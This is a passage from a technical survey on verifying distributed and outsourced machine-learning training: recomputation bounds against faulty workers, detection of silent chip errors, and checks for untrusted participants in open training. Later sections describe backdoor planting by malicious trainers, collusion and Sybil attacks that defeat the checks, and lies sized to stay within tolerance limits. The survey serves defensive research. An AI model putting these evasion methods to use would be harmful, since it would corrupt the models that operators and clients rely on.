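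Allowing a wider choice of assignments requires more messages. Suppose 48 workers, five of them faulty, process 10,000 examples with six copies each. Settling every dispute requires sending at most 3,080 numbers, since 44 workers must answer each question. With groups of six, it requires 55 numbers and some single-bit replies. Both amounts are tiny compared with a gradient of a million entries.

The other disadvantage is that extra copies help less. The server may need q + 1 − u recomputations instead of ⌊q/u⌋. With ten faulty workers and 15 copies (u = 5), that means six recomputations instead of two. Jain and colleagues left open whether every such assignment could achieve the lower number.

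### The symmetrization attack

Hofmeister and colleagues proved that ⌊q/u⌋ is also the minimum for groups. Their proof uses what they call a symmetrization attack, in which the faulty workers arrange their claims so that several explanations look equally good.

Consider a group of six workers, four of them faulty, so that q = 4 and u = 2. The attacker chooses two examples, A and B, and splits the faulty workers into two pairs. Each pair lies about one example, and all other claims are true:

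| Workers | Claim for A | Claim for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 4 |

Three explanations fit these claims, and each requires exactly four faulty workers:

| Correct A | Correct B | Sum | Faulty workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 1, 2, 5 and 6 |

If the server computes A and gets 5, it exposes workers 1 and 2 and rules out the second explanation. The other two explanations remain, with sums of 9 and 15, so the server must also compute B. If it computes B first and gets 4, it must still compute A. Asking the workers more questions doesn't help, because each one answers consistently with its claims.

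The general argument has four steps:

1. The attacker splits the q faulty workers into ⌊q/u⌋ teams of u workers, ignoring any left over. Each team lies about a different example, and its members all give the same wrong value.
2. On each attacked example, u workers claim one value and the other q claim another. Either the u workers are wrong, or they are right and the other q are wrong. Both possibilities are within the limit of q faulty workers.
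3. Both possibilities also fit the claims about the other attacked examples. If the u workers are honest, the other q include all the other teams, whose lies are then no surprise.
4. If the server computes fewer than ⌊q/u⌋ gradients, it leaves out at least one attacked example. The two possibilities for that example give different sums but look the same to the server, so no rule can always choose the right one.

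The server also cannot just treat the larger side as correct. The attacker chooses at random which of the possibilities to make true, so any fixed guess will sometimes be wrong.

### The largest block in the assignment

In a group, every worker holds every example, which makes step 3 easy for the attacker. Rajesh and colleagues studied the case where workers hold different files. They also gave the server the harder task of recovering the correct result for every file, not only the sum.

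Suppose six workers may be faulty and each file has seven copies, so q = 6 and u = 1. There are 12 workers and 12 files in a cyclic assignment. The attacker uses four faulty workers, each of which lies about one file:

| File | Holders | Worker that lies about it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 to 10 | 7 |

Worker 4 could be correct about file 1 if the file's other six holders, workers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, were faulty. Those six include workers 5, 6 and 7, so this would also explain the disagreements on files 2, 3 and 4. Similar explanations exist for the other three files, and the server has to compute all four files.

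Now suppose the attacker adds a fifth lie, by worker 8 about file 5, which workers 5 to 11 hold. Worker 8 doesn't hold file 1. If worker 4 were right about file 1, six other workers would be faulty. Worker 8 disagrees with workers 9, 10 and 11 about file 5, so at least one of these four, none of whom is among the six, would also be faulty. That makes at least seven faulty workers, which is over the limit, so the server can conclude, without computing anything, that worker 4 lied.

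The attack thus works only if every lying worker holds every attacked file. In the table that shows which worker holds which file, an attack on k files needs k files and uk workers whose entries are all 1. If k* is the largest k for which the table contains such a block, the attacker can force at least

min{k*, ⌊q/u⌋} recomputations.

In the cyclic assignment, one file has seven holders, two neighbouring files have six in common, three have five, four have four and five have three. An attack on four files needs four common holders, which is just possible. An attack on five files needs five, but there are only three. Hence k* = 4. When the number of files is λ times the number of workers, for a whole number λ, the formula is

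k* = ⌊(r + 1) / (u + 1/λ)⌋,

which gives ⌊8/2⌋ = 4 here. If the layout offered no help, as in a group, the server might need ⌊6/1⌋ = 6.

Rajesh and colleagues also gave a procedure that never needs more than this minimum in such cyclic assignments. All workers send all their results. The server rejects any value returned by fewer than u workers, then computes the files with the most disagreement. Computing each of these files exposes more than u faulty workers. When only u workers disagree with the rest on each disputed file, the server compares the files in pairs, looks for contradictions like the one with worker 8, and computes whatever is still in doubt.

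In the example, this takes 84 results, seven for each of the 12 files. Another version reduces communication by having one holder of each file send its result while the others each send a single bit to accept or reject it. The server may have to repeat this with different holders sending the results, but it receives at most 17 full results and needs no additional recomputations.

The advantage of the cyclic layout disappears quickly as the number of files grows, because the extra files have the same holders as existing ones and so create larger blocks in the table. The minimum is five recomputations with 24 files and six with 36, and six is also the minimum for a group. More copies can also remove the advantage. With eight copies and 12 files, the limit is three recomputations with or without the cyclic layout.

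A method that needs fewer recomputations can still give the server more work. If a batch of 12,000 examples is split into 12 files, each file has 1,000 examples, so recomputing four files means computing 4,000 gradients. The questioning method for groups would need at most six gradients, because it narrows each dispute to a single example. The block result is therefore most useful for tasks that the server can't divide further or whose results it needs one by one.

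Avoiding large overlaps between workers also limits how many recomputations the symmetrization attack can force. In the Latin-square assignment, no two workers share more than one file, so k* = 1 and the attack can force only one recomputation.

### A majority of adversarial workers

Trusted recomputation does not need the honest majority that Gupta and Vaidya's method requires. Hofmeister and colleagues' calculations include a cluster of ten workers, nine of them faulty. Each gradient then needs q + 1 = 10 copies, so every worker processes the whole batch and the cluster achieves no more than a single honest machine would. In a cluster of 1,000 workers with 900 faulty ones, each gradient would need 901 copies.

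*Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by making different assumptions. It divides a calculation into tasks, some of which need the results of others. A reliable supervisor assigns the tasks to randomly chosen workers, each of which is adversarial with probability at most β, where β can be any constant below 1. Reliable machines provide the input and collect the final output. Most importantly, anyone can check a result with much less work than it takes to compute it.

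Such checks exist for some calculations. Freivalds' algorithm, for example, tests whether a matrix C is the product of A and B by multiplying by a random vector x and comparing Cx with A(Bx), which takes far less work than multiplying A and B again. With such a check, one honest worker is enough, even if all the others return wrong results and the adversary would win a vote.

The supervisor assigns many workers to each task, one after another. A new worker first asks some of the task's earlier workers for their results and checks them. If one is correct, the new worker keeps it and passes it on when asked, without doing the calculation itself. Otherwise, it collects and checks the results of the preceding tasks, then does the calculation for its own task.

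If 90% of workers are adversarial, picking 132 workers at random for each task leaves less than a one-in-a-million chance that a given task gets no honest worker. About 13 of the 132 will be honest, but most of them only have to check a result. Augustine and colleagues proved that, as the number of tasks grows, the average number of honest workers carrying out each task approaches one, and that the whole calculation succeeds with high probability. The number of workers per task grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks. An earlier version of the approach, for tasks arranged in a chain, tolerated at most one adversarial worker in 12.

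These results do not carry over directly to training neural networks. Augustine and colleagues assume that a check requiring little computation is available and focus on scheduling the tasks. Hofmeister and colleagues point out that methods for linear and polynomial calculations, including Freivalds' algorithm, do not apply to the highly non-linear gradients used in machine learning. Unless someone finds a way to check a whole gradient with much less computation than calculating it takes, each honest worker would have to repeat the calculation to verify it, which would eliminate the saving.

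## Finding faulty chips in large training runs (2025 to 2026)

In a company's own data centre, wrong results come from faulty chips rather than attackers. Most hardware failures stop the job or raise an error, but in silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without warning and training continues with it. Operators can catch these errors by repeating calculations and comparing the results. This takes far fewer repeats than defending against attackers, because faulty chips do not coordinate their errors.

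### How a chip goes wrong unnoticed

Memory in data centres uses error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a piece of data and detect two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that these codes do not protect arithmetic. If a circuit multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the memory stores the wrong product as valid data.

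Radiation can briefly disturb a healthy chip, but lasting defects seem to be the main cause of errors in training clusters. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the confirmed cases, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

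A defect may appear only with certain numbers or operations. One GPU made errors only on inputs within particular ranges. Four others multiplied matrices correctly in both 16-bit number formats tested but failed in at least one other format. Synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs.

### How often it happens

The best-known figures on silent data corruption date from 2023 and 2024. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's report that it caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate that it occurred once every week or two while training Gemini. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), Llama 3 ran on 16,384 GPUs, and Meta's hardware failed about every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption caused only about 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions.

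*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer count from AEGIS, a detection system that found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Meta's figures work out to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but they include only errors that interrupted training. Only three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance caused a visible failure. ByteDance's rate fell as operators removed bad GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half of the deployment to five in the second.

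### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent errors. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at the same time, using software that fixed the order of every operation. All the healthy machines produced exactly the same numbers, so any different number from a faulty machine was an error.

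A wrong result becomes the input to the next calculation, which makes new errors hard to separate from inherited ones. The researchers therefore ran three kinds of test:

- To study single submodules, the building blocks of each layer of the model, they replaced the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after every submodule.
- To study single training steps, they let errors spread within a step and then copied the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one.
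- To study whole runs, they corrected nothing.

In the submodule tests, 12 of the 15 machines made errors. The worst got nearly 3% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while several others got at most a few in a billion wrong. The errors came in bursts, and some values were off by more than 100 times the correct value. But the gradient for a whole step was never off by more than 5.1% of its length, and on 12 of the machines it was off by less than 2%.

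In a cluster of 1,000 workers, a 5.1% error in one worker's gradient would shift the average by only about 0.005% of that gradient's length.

In the pre-training runs, the loss on the faulty machines stayed almost identical to the healthy machine's, but their parameters drifted away from its parameters. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model quickly began to drift. The models drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that errors only have to push training onto a different path, and the shape of the loss surface then largely determines how fast the paths separate.

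Training can follow a different path without producing a worse model. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished model with 7 billion parameters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as the one from the healthy machine, and their answers differed from that model's by no more than reordering the training data would cause. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training and accuracy on one set fell to zero, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, and training recovered.

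Checking for errors also changed how often they occurred. One machine rarely made mistakes when the researchers checked every submodule but made them at every step when they checked once per step, probably because the frequent checks left the chip less busy. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, a follow-up study on faulty hardware, found that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is. When training larger models, the researchers saw errors produce NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation.

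### Injecting errors on purpose

Faulty machines are scarce, and researchers can't choose where or when they fail. So for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and fixed individual signals at 0 or 1, as a permanent defect might. Of the roughly 600 million wrong values that resulted, about half were zeros. Only 1.01% were infinite or NaN, which software can check for most easily. The rest looked like ordinary numbers, and fewer than 40% of those differed from the correct value by a single bit.

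Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in matrix multiplications on one GPU while training models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In tests on the smallest model, flips in a number's sign or digits had no measurable effect on the loss, but flips in its exponent, which sets its scale, did. Nearly all the harm came from errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, was much more robust.

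Exponent bits flipped least often in Tung and colleagues' simulation, so real defects may hit the most damaging bits less often than these tests did. But the tests did not include zeros, which made up half of the simulated errors.

Faults that occurred about every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps each raised the loss after 10,000 steps from 3.25 to 3.37 in the 350-million-parameter model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest one. An average fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues chose these rates as a stress test, and real faults are much rarer.

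They also found a weakness in gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. If one wrong value makes the length infinite, clipping multiplies the entire gradient by zero. In distributed training, one faulty chip could waste every machine's work for that step.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of two models with about 130 million parameters each. In the forward pass, errors in the "query" and "key" vectors, which determine how strongly each word influences the others, did the most lasting damage. These errors barely changed the loss when they occurred, while errors in most other places caused larger jumps in the loss that later faded. An operator who watches only the loss may miss the errors with the longest-lasting effects.

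### Why two copies are usually enough

Two copies of a calculation are enough to detect independent faults, and an operator will rarely pair two faulty chips. ZenML, a software company that summarises engineering reports, says Meta estimates about one silent fault per thousand devices. At that rate, both chips would be defective in about one in a million random pairs, and an error would escape detection only if both made the same mistake on the same calculation.

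A third copy is needed only when the first two don't match, as in Gupta and Vaidya's reactive redundancy. The operator can then go back to a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and redo the work.

Two copies are not enough if the faults have a common cause, such as a design flaw shared by all the chips.

In a cluster of identical chips, an operator can make healthy ones return exactly equal results by fixing the order of all calculations and messages. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the time per step changed by less than 0.01%.

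Running everything twice on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would still use half of its capacity to catch about one incident a week, at the rate AEGIS recorded. The newer methods therefore repeat only part of the work.

### Using repeats that are already part of training

Large training runs often save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this second calculation to check the first. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, the backward pass normally takes about two, so a training step with recomputation takes about four. Duplicating the backward pass adds two more, so checking everything increases computation by about 50% instead of 100%. According to Xia and colleagues, SpareTrain also reduces the overhead by using time when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

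AEGIS uses the same repeats but does not duplicate the whole backward pass. It reduces each set of results to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprints. An error in the first calculation of a chain usually carries through to the end, so the system needs to check only the final result of each chain.

For matrix multiplications that training does not repeat, AEGIS uses a checksum. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices:

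A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), and C = AB = (19 22; 43 50),

where a semicolon separates the rows. The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these two sums also gives 41 and 93. If the chip returned 60 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 103 and the check would fail. This is Freivalds' algorithm with a vector of ones in place of a random one, applied to the multiplications that take up most of the computing time.

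Ma and colleagues could not reliably detect errors with checksums on their faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults lay outside the circuits for matrix multiplication. Lei and colleagues add that training uses low-precision numbers, so rounding alone can make the two sums differ. The chip adds up products at higher precision before rounding the result, so AEGIS takes its sums before the rounding. In tests with injected faults, checksums taken after rounding achieved comparable detection only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. When a difference still looks suspicious, AEGIS saves a small piece of the calculation and repeats it later, during idle time if possible. It reports an error only if the repeat gives a different result.

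In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, partly because it ran checksums on only a sample of the multiplications. With all checks running, the slowdown reached 2.6%. Repeated calculations detected 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums or warnings about unusual checksum differences detected the other six. The researchers later found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check.

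Lei and colleagues also tested eight machines that had shown silent errors before, running a training task ten times on each. AEGIS caught all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests caught two. The manufacturer's tests were at a disadvantage because all eight machines had passed such tests before entering the cluster. An earlier ByteDance study found that the manufacturer's tests caught about 70% of faulty GPUs.

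### Replaying a suspect step on other machines

When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers have to determine whether the software or a chip caused it. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* describes the usual response, which is to restart from a checkpoint and see whether the problem recurs. At ByteDance, engineers restarted one training job ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two runs, not in the next two, and then in several later runs at different steps. A software bug would normally have caused the jump at the same step each time, so the engineers took the affected machines out of service and found a defective GPU.

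ByteRobust, ByteDance's earlier system, looks for one bad machine among thousands by dividing the cluster in two different ways and repeating the same work in each part. For example, 16 machines can be divided into the rows and then the columns of a four-by-four grid. If the replay goes wrong in row 2 and column 3, the machine where they cross is the suspect. If the machines at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 2 are both faulty, the replay goes wrong in two rows and two columns, which leaves four suspects. An intermittent fault may also not appear in one of the replays.

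Such replays can take a long time if the engineers compare only the loss. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a defect that visibly changes the loss in 0.01% of steps could take nearly three times as much computation as the whole training run. Their system, SDCHunter, compares intermediate results instead, which reveal errors much earlier.

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so a group of GPUs holds one copy of the model and acts as a single worker. After an anomaly, SDCHunter works as follows:

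1. It splits the workers into two halves and gives both halves the same data, so that each worker has a partner doing identical work.
2. It compares fingerprints of the results that GPUs within each worker pass to one another. If two partners disagree, a third worker on spare machines repeats the calculation to show which one is faulty.
3. The operator removes the faulty worker's machines and resumes training from a checkpoint.
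4. Engineers then replay the step on the suspect machines and on healthy ones, comparing the results layer by layer. The place where they first differ identifies the defective GPU.

The initial replay takes fewer than 100 steps, with an overhead of less than 4%. Training can resume within an hour, and finding the defective GPU takes less than another hour while training continues elsewhere. By the time of the paper, the system had found 40 defective GPUs.

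In tests, SDCHunter detected 91% of injected faults, after three steps on average. It also caught every confirmed defective GPU in ByteDance's records, compared with 20% to 37.5% for stress tests and 25% for watching the loss and gradient. But the confirmed cases would not include GPUs whose errors nobody could reproduce.

### Recomputing only after an alarm

SDCHunter waits until something visibly goes wrong, by which time many updates may have passed. Altenbernd and colleagues check every update for sudden changes and recompute only the latest step when they find one. Their detector measures the typical size of the parameter changes in each part of the model and tracks the largest, R. It raises an alarm when R changes between two steps by more than

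μ / (α · √ΔG),

where μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, ΔG is the increase in the length of the gradient, and α sets the sensitivity. With their choice of α = 0.05, the limit is 10μ if the gradient's length rises by 4 and 2μ if it rises by 100. A sudden rise in the gradient thus makes the detector more sensitive. An infinite or NaN gradient always raises an alarm.

With this method, the loss after 10,000 steps returned to its normal level for all three model sizes, even with frequent faults. The checks slowed training by about 1% and caused no false alarms in runs without faults. The checks are designed to catch only large, harmful changes, so they would probably miss errors as small as many of those on Ma and colleagues' machines.

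Xia and colleagues tested this detector on two models, with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters, and got worse results. It slowed training by 11% to 12%, and when faults were small, about 60% of the harm to the final loss remained. Their own method, TrainSDC, repeats only the calculation of the queries and keys at every step, where errors are hardest to notice. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much each layer changes the size of the numbers passing through it and compares each worker's result with the median of the others. If either check fails, it recomputes the whole step.

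TrainSDC found every error in the queries and keys. Over the entire forward pass, it caught 71% of the injected faults in the larger model and 63% in the smaller one. It caught about 42% of faults that changed only ten values and 82% of those that changed 100,000. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without faults.

In the backward pass, TrainSDC limits the damage from errors rather than detecting them. Gradients are often tiny, so their exponents contain many zeros, and flipping one of those zeros to a 1 can make the gradient enormous. TrainSDC therefore multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵ during the calculation and divides them by 2¹⁵ before updating the model. More of the important exponent bits are then already 1, so a flip usually makes the number smaller. With both forms of protection, the final loss was almost the same as without faults.

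The costs and detection rates of these methods are:

| Method | What the machines compute again | Extra cost | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete duplication | Everything | 100% | Detects any mismatch |
| AEGIS (Lei and colleagues) | Suspicious parts of matrix multiplications | 0.86% in production | 8 of 8 faulty machines |
| SDCHunter (Zheng and colleagues) | Fewer than 100 steps after an anomaly | Under 4% during replay | 91% of injected faults |
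| Altenbernd and colleagues | One step after an alarm | About 1% | Normal final loss |
| TrainSDC (Xia and colleagues) | Queries and keys, and one step after an alarm | 1.65% and 6.76% | 71% and 63% of faults in the forward pass |

The detection rates are not directly comparable, because each team used different faults.

### A chip that repeats its mistake

Repeating a calculation on the same chip reveals an error only if the two results differ. If a damaged circuit always returns 38 instead of 36, both runs give 38 and the error goes undetected. A healthy second chip would return 36, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

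Altenbernd et al. and Xia et al. switched off their artificial faults during recomputation, so their results do not cover this case. Altenbernd et al. expect recomputation to usually give a different result, because the GPU may assign the work to different circuits. But software that makes results exactly repeatable can remove this variation. For example, ByteDance's software always assigns the same row of data to the same part of the chip for some operations.

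All the faults that Lei and colleagues observed were intermittent. On one GPU, only one of 50 identical training runs produced a different loss. However, AEGIS found most of its incidents by comparing two calculations on the same chip, which cannot reveal a fault that repeats exactly. To detect such a fault, an operator needs a checksum or a different chip. Zheng and colleagues' GPUs ranged from some that made errors in every replay to others that did so in only one replay in 100 million.

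Ma and colleagues suggest adding one spare worker that repeats a different worker's computation at each step and compares their gradients. Google used a similar check on standby machines when training Gemini. In a cluster of 100 workers, the spare would add 1% to the hardware and check each worker once every 100 steps. It would take at most 100 steps to catch a chip that makes an error in every step, but an average of 10,000 steps to catch one that makes an error in 1% of steps.

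## Checking untrusted workers in open training (2025 to 2026)

In open training, also called decentralised training, strangers train a model together over the internet, using their own machines. Companies such as Gensyn and Pluralis Research are developing software for it, so that people without a large data centre can pool their computing power. A data centre operator mainly has to find broken chips, but the organiser of an open run must also expect people who claim the reward without doing the work and people who want to sabotage the model.

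### What changes when strangers own the machines

Most methods described so far assume a trusted server with a fixed list of workers. In open training, workers join and leave during the run, and an assignment pattern built for exactly 15 workers no longer works when one disconnects. In SWARM, a system for open training, coordinating machines instead send each piece of work to any free worker.

Open training also needs a way to settle disputes. Some designs leave the decision to the client who ordered the training, and others to a committee of participants. A third option is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain and no single participant can rewrite.

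Large models don't fit on one participant's machine, so organisers divide the model's layers into stages, which is called pipeline parallelism. A worker in stage 2 runs its layers on the activations (intermediate results) from stage 1 and passes new activations to stage 3. In the backward pass, gradients travel through the stages in reverse. Several workers hold copies of each stage and process different data.

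A server that collects finished gradients can compare them before it updates the model. A false activation, however, goes straight into another worker's calculation, so an honest worker in stage 3 may return strange results because of a malicious worker in stage 1. *SENTINEL*, a paper by Pluralis Research, reports a test in which a quarter of the workers maliciously sent zeros. The final loss was 11.8 when the zeros replaced activations and 3.9 when they replaced gradients, compared with 3.8 without an attack.

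### One owner posing as many workers

Any limit on the number of faulty workers is meaningless if one person can register as many workers as he likes, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose 100 honest people register one worker each and an attacker registers 200. If the organiser gives each task to two workers at random, the attacker receives both copies 44% of the time and can return the same invented result twice. With five copies, he still receives all of them 13% of the time, and he can raise that figure by registering more workers.

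An organiser can make false identities expensive by requiring a deposit for each one. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a design from Gensyn, adds that the machines' owners should be unlikely to collude or to rely on the same data centre. Two honest companies that rent from the same data centre could return the same wrong result.

Placing workers in random stages prevents an attacker from concentrating his workers in one of them, but it doesn't limit how many he has. *SENTINEL* gives a condition under which honest workers form a majority in every stage. With p stages of d workers each, this holds with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the number of malicious workers is at most

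dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε)).

For 16 stages of 100 workers and ε = 1%, the formula allows 492 malicious workers out of 1,600. For 16 stages of eight workers, the size of the paper's main test, it gives a negative number and so provides no guarantee. The formula is cautious, since three malicious workers can never make up half of an eight-worker stage, but it shows that random placement is much more reliable when each stage has many workers.

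### Why honest copies differ

Comparing copies is simplest when honest workers return exactly equal results. On different hardware they often don't, because computers round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4: the first sum is 100.4, which rounds to 100. The second is again 100.4, so the result is 100.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4): the first sum is 0.8. The second is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

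Neither computer is faulty, since both followed the rules of arithmetic they were built for. Real chips keep more digits, but one entry of a gradient can be the sum of a very large number of products. A GPU divides such a sum among many small processors and adds up their partial results. Chips with different numbers of processors or amounts of memory divide it differently. Even on the same chip, the order of addition can depend on how the software arranges the numbers in memory.

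ByteDance's engineers found that fixing the order of additions adds almost no overhead in a data centre with identical chips. In open training, participants use whatever hardware they own, so an organiser has to either make very different chips add in the same order or accept results that are only nearly equal.

Treating nearly equal results as matching also complicates voting. Suppose two results match if they differ by at most 0.05, and three workers return 1.00, 1.04 and 1.08. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. The server has to decide which results to group together instead of just counting identical ones, and a malicious worker can choose its result to influence that decision.

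### Fixing the order of every addition

Gensyn's software library, RepOps, makes different chips add in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets a GPU calculate many entries at once, but it adds up the products within each entry one after another in a fixed order. This leaves part of the chip idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer training took than with the usual software:

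| Model | T4 (16 GB of memory) | A100 (40 GB of memory) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | 258% longer | 312% longer |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 374% longer | 67% longer |

The library supports only 32-bit numbers because chips follow a common standard for them more consistently than for 16-bit numbers, which save memory and time. Each copy of the training must also fit on a single GPU. Extending the method to models spread over several GPUs would require fixing the order in which the GPUs combine their results, which the researchers left to future work.

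With exact equality, two copies are enough if one comes from an honest worker. When the copies differ, Verde finds the first point at which they diverge. Suppose two workers, called trainers in the paper, each complete 8,000 training steps and save a checkpoint every 400 steps:

1. Each sends a hash of every checkpoint, a short code that changes if any number in the checkpoint changes. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
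2. The workers repeat those 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. They then repeat the disputed 20 steps and send a hash after each one. This identifies the first disputed step.
3. They repeat that step and send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in it. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
4. If the workers agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee performs the operation and rejects the worker with the wrong result. If they disagree about the inputs or the type of operation, it can settle the matter from the earlier hashes or the client's instructions.

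Verde narrows a dispute to one operation, whereas the method for groups described earlier narrows it to one training example. Verde's workers repeat about 5% of the training. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power it takes to run the model, so a client with an ordinary computer can be the referee.

Most of the extra computing time comes from the second copy and the fixed order. On the A100, training the billion-parameter model twice with RepOps takes about 3.3 times as much computing time as training it once with ordinary software, and on the T4 it takes about 9.5 times as much. Cryptographic proofs need no second copy but take far more computing time. Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much as the calculation itself.

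If every worker lies, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining worker's wrong result. The paper reports the library's speed but no training run with untrusted participants. Using a blockchain program as the referee would take further work, because the most common platform for such programs has no built-in support for floating-point numbers.

### Measuring how much honest gradients differ

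*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets every chip add numbers in its own order and measures how much honest results differ. The method is for a client who hires one company, the provider, to adapt an existing model. It is optimistic, meaning the client accepts the training unless a random check finds a problem.

Before training, the client or a testing service runs the same honest training steps on different GPUs. The researchers used nine Nvidia GPU models and one from AMD. They recorded the largest difference for each gradient entry, calculated percentiles of these differences, and multiplied each percentile by three to get the limits.

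The provider then trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, such as every 2,000 steps. It publishes a hash of the saved states on a blockchain so that it can't change them later. The system chooses random intervals to check only after the hash is published. Each member of a committee starts from the saved state at the beginning of a chosen interval and repeats the steps. The member then calculates the gradient for the same batch twice, once with its own final parameters and once with the provider's. If the differences exceed the limit at any percentile, the member rejects the interval.

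A change in a small part of the gradient might barely affect its overall length, but using many percentiles makes such a change harder to hide. Honest work rarely failed the committee's test. Even without the factor of three, the test rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With the factor, but with limits from a different dataset, it rejected at most 1.1% of intervals.

The researchers simulated providers that skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated at lower numerical precision or altered the data. The test caught every attacked interval. The average difference ranged from about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit, depending on the attack and model.

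In an estimate for a million training steps, a committee of five that checked 5% of the intervals added 14.3% to the computation. Saving the state only every 2,000 steps reduced the provider's storage from 90.6 terabytes to 46.5 gigabytes. These figures are for training about 25 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model.

A provider that alters only one interval still has a 95% chance of avoiding a check. OVIG therefore relies on a deposit that the provider loses if the committee rejects its work. Suppose a job pays $100 and a third party offers the provider $50 to tamper with one interval. If the check catches this 5% of the time and wrongly rejects honest work 0.5% of the time, the deposit must be more than about $956 for honest work to be more profitable. Deposits don't deter an attacker who cares more about the sabotage than the money. OVIG also needs an honest majority on the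 committee, so the organiser must prevent one person from joining under several names.

### Comparing how the models behave

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) allows honest copies to differ much more. It aims to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger. For example, a model might recognise road signs correctly except when a sign has a small white square in one corner.

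In their method, the client hires one cloud company to train the model and divides the work into sub-runs of, for example, 2,000 steps. The client has several other companies repeat some of the sub-runs from the same starting point. Honest companies may process the data in a different order or crop the images differently, so their models differ by more than rounding errors. But these models all learn the same task, whereas a malicious company's model also learns a backdoor.

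The client compares the models' behaviour with a measure called Zest, which hides random parts of some test images and records how each model's answers change. These changes show which parts of an image each model relies on, and two models count as close if they rely on similar parts.

With 16 companies, eight of them honest, there are 120 pairs of models. In the 28 pairs where both companies are honest, the two models should be about the same distance apart. The client looks for the 28 distances that vary least and treats them as the honest cluster. It then uses a statistical test to check whether a company's distances to seven other models fit that cluster.

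In 15 experiments with 16 companies each, the method classified 239 of the 240 companies correctly, or 99.6%. Its only error was to classify an honest company as malicious. It needed about six honest companies to reach 95% accuracy, regardless of the total number of companies. When the researchers raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest companies' models differed so much that they no longer formed a recognisable cluster.

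In an example with 45 sub-runs, repeating three of them at each of 15 other companies would double the total computation and give the client a one-in-15 chance of catching a company that planted a backdoor in a single sub-run. Jia and colleagues point out that later training often removes a backdoor if the attacker doesn't keep reinforcing it, so an attacker may have to take that risk more than once.

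The method also assumes that malicious companies don't collude and that each uses a different backdoor. If all eight returned the same backdoored model, the 28 distances between their models would be zero. The client would mistake these for the honest cluster and accuse the honest companies. In an open network, one person with eight false identities could carry out this attack.

### How much room a tolerance leaves

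The attacks tested against Aspis far exceeded the server's tolerance, but a careful liar would stay just within it. Su and colleagues tested how much such a liar could achieve. Their attacker adds a second gradient to the correct one:

false gradient = correct gradient + λ · gradient towards a chosen wrong answer.

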